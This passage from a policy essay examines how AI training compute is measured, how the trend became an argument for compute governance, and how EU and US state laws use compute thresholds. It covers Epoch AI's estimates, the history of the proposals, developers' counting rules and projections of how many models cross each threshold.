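| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Chip Sales | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Financial reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates |
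| AI Chip Owners | Who owns the chips | Estimates by company, chip type and quarter |
| AI Chip Users | How much compute five leading developers use | Power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates, data center analysis |
| GPU Clusters | Individual large clusters | More than 500 clusters |
| AI Data Centers | Power, location and construction schedule of large sites | Satellite images and permits |

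The chip sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported when the dataset came out in January. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

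The cluster data are much less complete. Epoch AI estimates in its documentation that they cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so they are better for studying individual clusters than for measuring global capacity.

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. For a regulator interested in who can train the largest models, the number of chips a developer uses is more relevant than the number it owns, but harder to estimate.

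Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay for installation. It then divides the capacity by the power each type of chip needs. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. One gigawatt can therefore supply 690,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, or 1.2 million if they are GB200s.

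Based on power, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

The evidence for other developers is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million, relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Meta's AI lab (1.0 million), it is hard to decide which of the parent company's chips to count, since many run advertising or recommendation systems. The estimate for SpaceXAI, 615,000, has the narrowest interval.

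### How fast the new measures are growing

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 2023 to 2025 | 3× |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023 to 2025 | 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | To 2026 | 3× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to 2026 | 4× |

The first rate comes from Juniewicz and You (2026), *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth was much faster in 2023, at about 6×, when demand surged after ChatGPT's release. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

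Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). The recent figures are unusually reliable because Anthropic had to disclose its costs before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, which was less than Anthropic spent in the third quarter. The same filing describes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

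Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because prices change. If chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, a fourfold rise in spending buys about six times as much compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and at those prices the same increase in spending buys only about three times as much.

A company's total compute can set an upper limit on the size of its training runs, but the limit is very loose. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a single year-long run at 40% utilization, the run would have used about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 40 times as much as the largest known run.

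## How the trend became an argument for governing compute

The people at OpenAI who first measured the growth of training compute recommended foresight in a 2018 post and more money for academic research in a 2019 addendum, but they did not propose regulating compute. The idea of governing AI through its hardware came from separate work, and researchers combined it with the trend data between 2021 and 2024. The data support the combined argument's claims about rising costs and the small number of developers at the frontier, but its claims about capability, risk and enforcement need other evidence.

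### What OpenAI asked for

In a 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that it was "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid increases in capabilities justified starting early. This argument doesn't depend on an accurate forecast, so it still applied after the 3.4-month doubling trend failed to hold. The post did not propose reporting duties or limits on compute.

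OpenAI was more specific in the addendum, suggesting that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming more computationally intensive and therefore more expensive. It had already asked Congress for this, and had proposed to NIST, the US standards agency, that academia and industry share dedicated computing clusters for testing the safety of AI systems. OpenAI was treating the cost of compute as a problem that subsidies could ease. Later authors pointed out that high costs also make regulation easier, because they leave fewer developers to regulate.

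People disagreed about what the trend meant for AI progress. Greg Brockman of OpenAI used it to argue that "near-term AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) was plausible. Ben Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. In *On AI and Compute* (2019), John Crox explained the disagreement by treating capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. On this view, people already knew roughly what AI could do in 2018, so if reaching that level had taken far more compute than they realized, the algorithms must have been worse than they thought, and further progress would be expensive.

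Crox was less pessimistic than Garfinkel because he thought people could not judge AI's capabilities precisely. But he expected that the last breakthroughs on the way to human-level AI would probably be in software, which is harder to monitor than hardware. If he is right, governments that monitor compute could get little warning of the most important advances.

### Hardware as a point of control

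Two months before OpenAI's post, Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that governments could influence AI through its hardware. Hwang thought most policy reports mentioned computing power only to say that there was now much more of it. He was more interested in who designs the chips, where they are made and who can buy them. He called hardware "one tangible point of control" because chip production is more centralized and easier to monitor than software or data. The tools he had in mind were mainly export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chip makers and standards for chip design.

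Hwang's argument depends on advanced AI needing many chips, not on how fast training compute grows. Chips would still be a useful point of control if compute per model doubled only every two years. He warned that this advantage "may not be permanent", because new methods might let models learn from fewer examples and so need less compute. Worries about access to chips could speed up the search for such methods.

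In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim combined the trend with the case for hardware controls. Using 45 systems, he estimated that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. He mainly wanted to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but he also argued that compute is unusually governable because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He suggested that governments could restrict access for developers who neglect safety, and that research on compute could help "inform policymaking, and potentially regulate access to compute".

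Heim drew a stronger policy conclusion than OpenAI, even though his doubling time implies growth of 3.8× a year and OpenAI's implies 11.5×. The argument requires only that training compute grow faster than chips get cheaper, so that the cost of a leading model keeps rising.

### From monitoring to regulation

In the same year, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's addendum and since moved to Anthropic, proposed that governments track AI much as they track inflation or road traffic. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) has only a little about compute and much more about testing deployed systems for bias and following progress on benchmarks. It cites the 2018 post as an example of what governments could learn by reading research papers. Like the addendum, it connects such findings to funding.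 If the compute for some kind of project becomes ten to a hundred times more expensive, Whittlestone and Clark want governments to make sure that some researchers can still afford it.

They also saw a "direct relationship" between the compute used to develop language models and the models' potential for benefit and harm. They suggested that monitoring where developers use large amounts of compute could therefore give governments "early awareness" of who is likely to build highly capable systems. Their evidence for the relationship was the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who did not measure harm, so the claim was a plausible guess that went beyond that evidence.

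Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to demand access to companies' internal intellectual property. Governments could do without that access in 2021, when papers still contained many of the necessary details. Today, a government that relied on published papers would miss most of the largest training runs.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went beyond monitoring and proposed binding rules. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a means of enforcement, possibly including licenses to develop or release such models.

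A regulator applying these rules would have to decide which models they cover before anyone knows what the models can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as an initial method, looking at models trained with more than "some very large amount of computational resources". Some of the authors preferred to cover any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, which a regulator could identify by checking whether a model used more training compute than any already deployed.

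They also suggested using compute to prevent sudden jumps in capability. A safety standard could limit how much more training compute a new model may use than the largest model known to be safe, after adjusting for better algorithms. Suppose the safe model took 10^26 FLOP, the limit is a threefold increase, and training methods have since become twice as efficient. The new model could then use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

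Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal relies partly on highly capable models remaining expensive to develop. They thought that if millions of people could afford to make one, governments might have to focus on how people use the models and on defending against dangerous uses.

### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated

Sastry and colleagues make the most detailed case for compute governance in a 2024 paper. They argue that compute is important to AI and that governments can feasibly control it.

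They use the trend to show that compute is important. Training compute had grown about 4× a year (doubling every six months), while the computing power a dollar could buy had grown only 1.3× to 1.4× a year (doubling every two to two and a half years). Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in spending of about 3× a year. They argue that developers would be unlikely to keep raising their spending this fast unless more compute reliably made their models better.

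Their case that governments can control compute is based on four properties:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and storage. Large data centers are hard to hide, although some could be underground or inside other industrial buildings.
- **Excludability.** Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
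- **Quantifiability.** Governments can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. It is much harder to measure the talent of a research team.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model itself:

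| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, but compute's advantage over the other inputs seems real. Most of the evidence for it comes from the physical nature of chips and the structure of the industry, as in Hwang's paper, and very little comes from the growth of training compute.

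The paper describes twelve ways to use compute in governance, and its authors disagree about which are desirable. The mildest is estimating developers' capabilities from public information. The most drastic include letting a regulator disable chips remotely and requiring several parties to approve large training runs. More drastic measures should require stronger evidence. If compute turns out to be a poor guide to risk, a reporting rule creates some needless paperwork, but disabling chips could stop valuable research.

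Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the paper, developed the stronger options in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield proposes that governments first require developers to notify them of large training runs, and perhaps eventually to get approval before starting one. An international agency would check that countries regulate their developers properly, and countries that did not could lose the right to import advanced chips.

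This plan depends heavily on the trend. Belfield uses Epoch AI's projection for 2030, when the largest training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that, so regulators could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, power were hard to concentrate in one place, or developers found much more efficient algorithms.

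### Testing the premises

Put together, the argument has seven premises:

1. Training a leading model takes a rapidly growing amount of compute.
2. The cost is rising so much that only a few developers can keep up.
3. It is possible to count how much compute goes into a model.
4. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
5. More capable models can do more harm.
6. Governments can find large collections of chips and control who uses them.
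7. Preventing the harm is worth the cost of the controls.

If all seven are true, governments have good reason to use compute to decide which developers to watch and, in the stronger versions of the argument, which training runs to stop.

The trend data strongly support the premise that training compute has grown rapidly, at least until mid-2025, after which the public record is too thin to judge. Combined with chip prices, the data also show that the cost of the largest training runs has risen.

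Few developers can train the largest models at any given time, but more can reach a particular level of compute as its price falls. According to figures Sastry and colleagues cite, the price of a fixed amount of compute halves every two to two and a half years, so a run that only the richest companies can afford today will be within reach of many more in a decade.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is largely true of chips but less true of training runs, and they acknowledge in a footnote that measures for training runs are not yet fully standardized. Outsiders often cannot estimate a run's compute from public information, so regulators need developers to report it and need some way to check the reports.

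The trend data measure only compute, which is an input, so they cannot show how compute relates to capability. Sastry and colleagues overlook this in a chart caption, where they say the rapid growth since 2010 "signifies" that the most capable models tend to use the most compute. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from scaling laws and benchmarks.

The premise that more capable models can do more harm is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the trend data. Anderljung and colleagues list the danger posed by advanced models among their main uncertainties, and point out that it depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws, for example, could be useful to both.

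Governments' ability to control chips depends on factories, export rules and computer networks. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues pointed to attempts to get around US export controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Better methods for splitting a training run across many small data centers would also make large runs harder to find, even if training compute kept growing.

Whether prevention justifies the burden of the controls is partly a value judgment. Sastry and colleagues would use compute controls only for risks that fines or lawsuits cannot handle afterward, such as a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

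There would still be a case for compute governance if training compute stopped growing, because the largest models would still need huge clusters and a few companies would still make the chips. But falling prices would let more developers catch up, so a regulator could no longer expect the number of companies at the frontier to stay small.

### Links between the measurers and the advocates

Several people worked on both the measurements and the policy proposals:

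| Person | Work on measurement | Work on policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Clark | Helped with OpenAI's 2018 post and co-wrote the 2019 addendum | Co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring |
| Girish Sastry | Co-wrote the 2019 addendum | Was a primary author of the 2024 paper |
| Lennart Heim | Estimated the trend in 2021 and co-wrote the 2022 study with Sevilla | Was a primary author of the 2024 paper and co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* |
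| Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez | Wrote the 2018 post | Gave feedback on the 2021 monitoring proposal |

Heim discussed his 2021 work with Jaime Sevilla, who led the 2022 study, and Markus Anderljung, who later co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers. Those two papers have six authors in common.

The acknowledgments in these papers include less information about funding. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative supported Heim's 2021 work through a summer fellowship. The 2024 paper has 19 authors, five of whom were at OpenAI. The 2023 paper has 24, nine of whom had ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. People at these companies know how developers train large models, but their employers have an interest in the rules. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that regulation based on industry expertise could favor the industry.

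These links are no reason to distrust the growth rates. The field was small, and people who study a trend naturally think about its consequences. Heim's own measurements showed slower growth than OpenAI's, and other researchers can check the public data. Lohn and Musser used the same 2018 trend to advise governments to put less emphasis on compute.

The overlap matters when judging how much support the argument has, because papers that share authors and data do not independently confirm each other, even when they come from different institutions. But the group was not closed to critics. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jeremy Howard, who became a prominent opponent of licensing, and one of their co-authors, Sara Hooker, later criticized compute thresholds.

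### The objection about concentration

Sastry and colleagues cite Howard and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who worry that requiring a license to use large amounts of compute would concentrate power. Established companies could afford to comply and could lobby for rules that keep competitors out, while governments would gain control over a resource that much of the economy needs. Hwang had already expected compute to strengthen the largest technology companies. Simulated practice can replace some real-world data, so a company with enough chips could enter an industry without first collecting data there.

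Supporters of compute governance accept much of this. Heim and colleagues call the approach a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe on civil liberties, and add that "some things are better ungoverned". Their main answer is to regulate only industrial-scale computing. In 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of advanced chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

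Sastry and colleagues also say that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. That seems considerably understated, because their footnote uses GPT-4's training compute, which is only a fifth of 10^26 operations. With their assumptions about price and utilization, the full 10^26 would cost about $520 million.

These figures are a good answer to the fear that the rules would burden students and small companies, but they do not address concentration among the largest companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments also police abuses of market power and support wide access to low-risk AI systems. These measures might help, but they would require separate policies.

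The objection is weak against a duty to report large training runs, since reporting doesn't stop anyone from competing. It is much stronger against licenses and Belfield's most ambitious proposal, a joint project between the US, its allies and AI companies that would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

### The objection that compute is a poor guide to risk

Some dangerous models may need little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, but its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's. A similar model designed to find new pathogens could be dangerous and still fall far below any compute limit meant for chatbots. A large model can also become more dangerous after training. Researchers removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

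Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies, much as Heim and Koessler do, that compute should only be an initial filter for deciding which models to test. It also accepts that compute is of little use against harms such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent. This is a reasonable defense of using compute to find large general models that need testing, but the filter would miss small specialized models, so governments need other rules for those.

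Even a filter that works today may stop working. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because the thing they measure no longer tracks what lawmakers care about. Algorithmic progress could cause this over time.

Sastry and colleagues answer that the newest abilities will still tend to appear first in the most expensive models, as long as scaling keeps working. Governments could use the time before cheaper models catch up to prepare defenses. They therefore expect compute governance to become less effective, and recommend reviewing its rules at least once a year. Wiblin and Harris (2023) reflected this in the title of their interview with Heim, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

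Some newer proposals depend less on the training compute of individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies whose total yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds some amount. This would cover experiments and internal security as well as final training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. Governments would still need to measure compute under both proposals, but mostly how much a company has or buys.

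## How compute thresholds in law depend on the measurements

The European Union and California now use training compute to determine which AI models face special legal duties, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while the American laws use 10^26. Lawmakers do not appear to have derived these thresholds from trend data, but as training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold every year.

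### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (in guidelines) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
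| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, plus registration | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same | Enacted in 2026 |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. His administration used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025 that the Commerce Department moved to rescind that May. A later order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute figure. It leaves that choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier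 AI Systems*.

The EU has two tiers. The AI Act does not define general-purpose models by compute, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

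The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Developers can contest this by providing evidence that the model itself does not pose systemic risk, but they cannot argue that their safeguards make it safe, and they must comply with the duties in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

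The three state laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all of them reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. According to the National Law Review, these duties are already in effect.

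New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to use nearly the same wording as California's law. One difference is that the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

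### Where the numbers came from

The Commission documented how it chose the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A recital of the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general-purpose. To turn this into a compute figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. The Commission had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

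These eight models show how developers trained small models in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of what a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can do. A model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would take only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A billion parameters therefore corresponds to 10^23 FLOP only because developers have recently trained small models on very large datasets.

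The guidelines contain no similar derivation of 10^25 FLOP. They repeat the Act's reason for using compute, that it helps identify high-impact capabilities, but this would support many other thresholds equally well. The timing suggests that legislators wanted to capture the leading models of 2023. When they reached their final agreement that December, only four models had passed 10^25 FLOP by current estimates, including GPT-4 at about twice the threshold.

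When the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in October 2023, it was almost five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so the reporting duty applied to future models. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 would have produced the first model above the threshold around March 2024. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, almost a year later. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly what growth of 5× a year would predict for the largest model by then. The trend predicted the size of the largest model more accurately than the date a model would cross the threshold, because developers don't train a record model every month.

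State legislators then reused the executive order's threshold of 10^26. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order. California first tried 10^26 in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that also required a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The threshold was five times the largest known training run when the order was issued, but a fifth of the largest by the time Illinois adopted it. Restoring the original margin would now require a threshold of about 2.4 × 10^27.

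California's legislators had access to trend data. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cites a projection that some models would use 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. It presents the projection as background on how fast AI is advancing and does not use it to calculate a threshold. If the projection for 2030 is right, the largest models will then use thousands of times more compute than the law's threshold. The analysis also describes SB 1047's limit as floating-point operations "per second", which would make it a measure of speed rather than total compute.

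Lawmakers planned for the thresholds becoming outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, although only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust part of the law's scope by regulation. New York's regulator must publish recommendations each year from 2028. The European Commission has the most freedom because it can change the EU's threshold without a new act of the legislature. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

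### How developers estimate their own compute

The EU's rules require developers to estimate a model's training compute before training begins. If the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method behind it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring the total, including after release.

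Developers can choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes the two methods OpenAI used in 2018, calling the one based on chip time "hardware-based" and the one that counts operations "architecture-based". Their estimates agreed to within 30% for five of the six systems OpenAI compared, and differed by about 40% for the sixth, Neural Architecture Search. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two estimates differ by 17%. A 30% margin is therefore realistic for a developer with good records, but it allows little guesswork.

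Developers' main advantage over outsiders is that they can measure utilization instead of assuming it. The Commission had to assume it in its examples, and estimated that one image model took about 10^23 FLOP to train by assuming that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. With the 33% that OpenAI usually assumed in 2018, the estimate falls to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold that the example was meant to support.

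Because of this margin, a reported figure near a threshold may be on the wrong side of it. With a 30% error, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could have used slightly less. The uncertainty is greater for anyone who relies on public information. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 FLOP. A 30% error could put six of those 25 below the threshold. With an error of 2.2×, the average for benchmark imputation, the number rises to 12.

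A regulator also needs a way to check the figures developers report. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods' results, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing results can expose false figures only for declared runs, so regulators also need the other two measures to find undeclared ones.

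### What goes into the total

The EU counts compute differently for each of its thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, they count nearly all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data if that data is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

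The Commission excludes several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access;
- testing a model without improving it;
- experiments that only teach the researchers something;
- training the larger model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The rule on discarded data can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly on text from Llama 3.1 405B, training the model and generating the text together take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept only a tenth of the generated text, generating all of it took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is then 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts a fairly small model above the threshold. If the developer had published the synthetic data, only the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of the training run would count.

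California and New York define training compute differently from the EU. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), and New York's wording is almost identical. Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, so a developer could reasonably report 1.2 × 10^24 operations in California and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU for the same model. Trend data would not fit either definition exactly, since Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately.

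Erben and colleagues recommend counting compute unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion, starting with everything that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights. The Commission's general rule is broader and covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This makes evasion harder but leaves more to interpretation, because it is harder to tell whether compute contributed to capabilities than whether it helped update the weights.

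The researchers also acknowledge that such advice can quickly become outdated, writing that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models spread. They add that they had to rely partly on informal conversations with company employees because few details were public. Two of the four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had also worked on the 2022 study of compute trends. People who measured the trend therefore helped shape how the EU applies its threshold, though there is no sign that the threshold's value came from their data.

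### How many models the thresholds capture

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too low for that, since Epoch AI counted 33 models above it and could not rule out another 22. Raising the threshold to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have left 10 to 18 models, including ten with numerical estimates and up to eight whose compute Epoch AI could not estimate.

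Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The number of developers matters for a regulator's workload because one company can use the same safety procedures and staff for several models.

Two projections from 2025 estimate how quickly the number of models could grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the largest typically used about 90% of all training compute.

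Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run. It assumed that the compute used in the largest run would grow 4.6× a year and the number of notable models released annually would grow 18% a year. It then distributed compute among the models according to the historical pattern.

| Cumulative number of models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
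| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) | about 10 | about 30 | – |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI projects 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The two projections agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both use Epoch AI's data on notable models.

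Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, since some of the intervals were wide and the method used data from the same years. The mid-2025 count of 33 models above 10^25 is a slightly better test, and it falls almost exactly halfway between their estimates of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

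The projections for 10^26 FLOP look much too high if we count only publicly known models. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that "only a handful" were above the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok-3 and Grok 4 clearly above it and Claude Opus 4 probably above it. GPT-4.5 is less certain because Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but its later analysis of OpenAI's chips implies about 2.6 × 10^26, which is above it. Even counting GPT-4.5, the total is four models, well below the 24 to 30 expected by the end of 2026 and below Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10.

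Secrecy probably explains much of this gap. Leading developers now have enough chips for such runs, and it would be surprising if none of the many models they released in 2026 had exceeded the threshold. Still, some of the gap may be real, because reasoning models let developers make progress without larger training runs.

The new laws may not make the public data on training compute more complete. California and New York require transparency reports to include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Developers must report training compute to the European Commission, but the Commission keeps the figure confidential. Regulators may soon know how many models are above each threshold while the public trend data become steadily less complete.

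### Thresholds that move

A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that sets a new threshold every three months, covering any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run at the start of the period. They estimate that this rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. With a factor of about three, it would capture 6 to 8.

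The median is steady, but the number of models could vary from year to year. The 90% intervals for the factor-of-ten rule have lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds between 25 and 35. The actual number rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 11 in 2023. Even so, a regulator could plan for this variation much more easily than for a total that more than triples in three years.

A moving threshold requires someone to know the size of the largest training run. Developers cannot tell from public information whether their next model will be within a factor of ten of a competitor's secret one, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold. If the regulator relied on the largest known run instead, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on a model from July 2025.

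The more serious problem is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Take again a dangerous ability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run at the time, and needs three times less compute each year. If the largest run grows 5× a year, a limit at one-tenth of it stops covering the cheapest model with that ability after t years, where

5 × 10^26 / 3^t = 5 × 10^25 × 5^t

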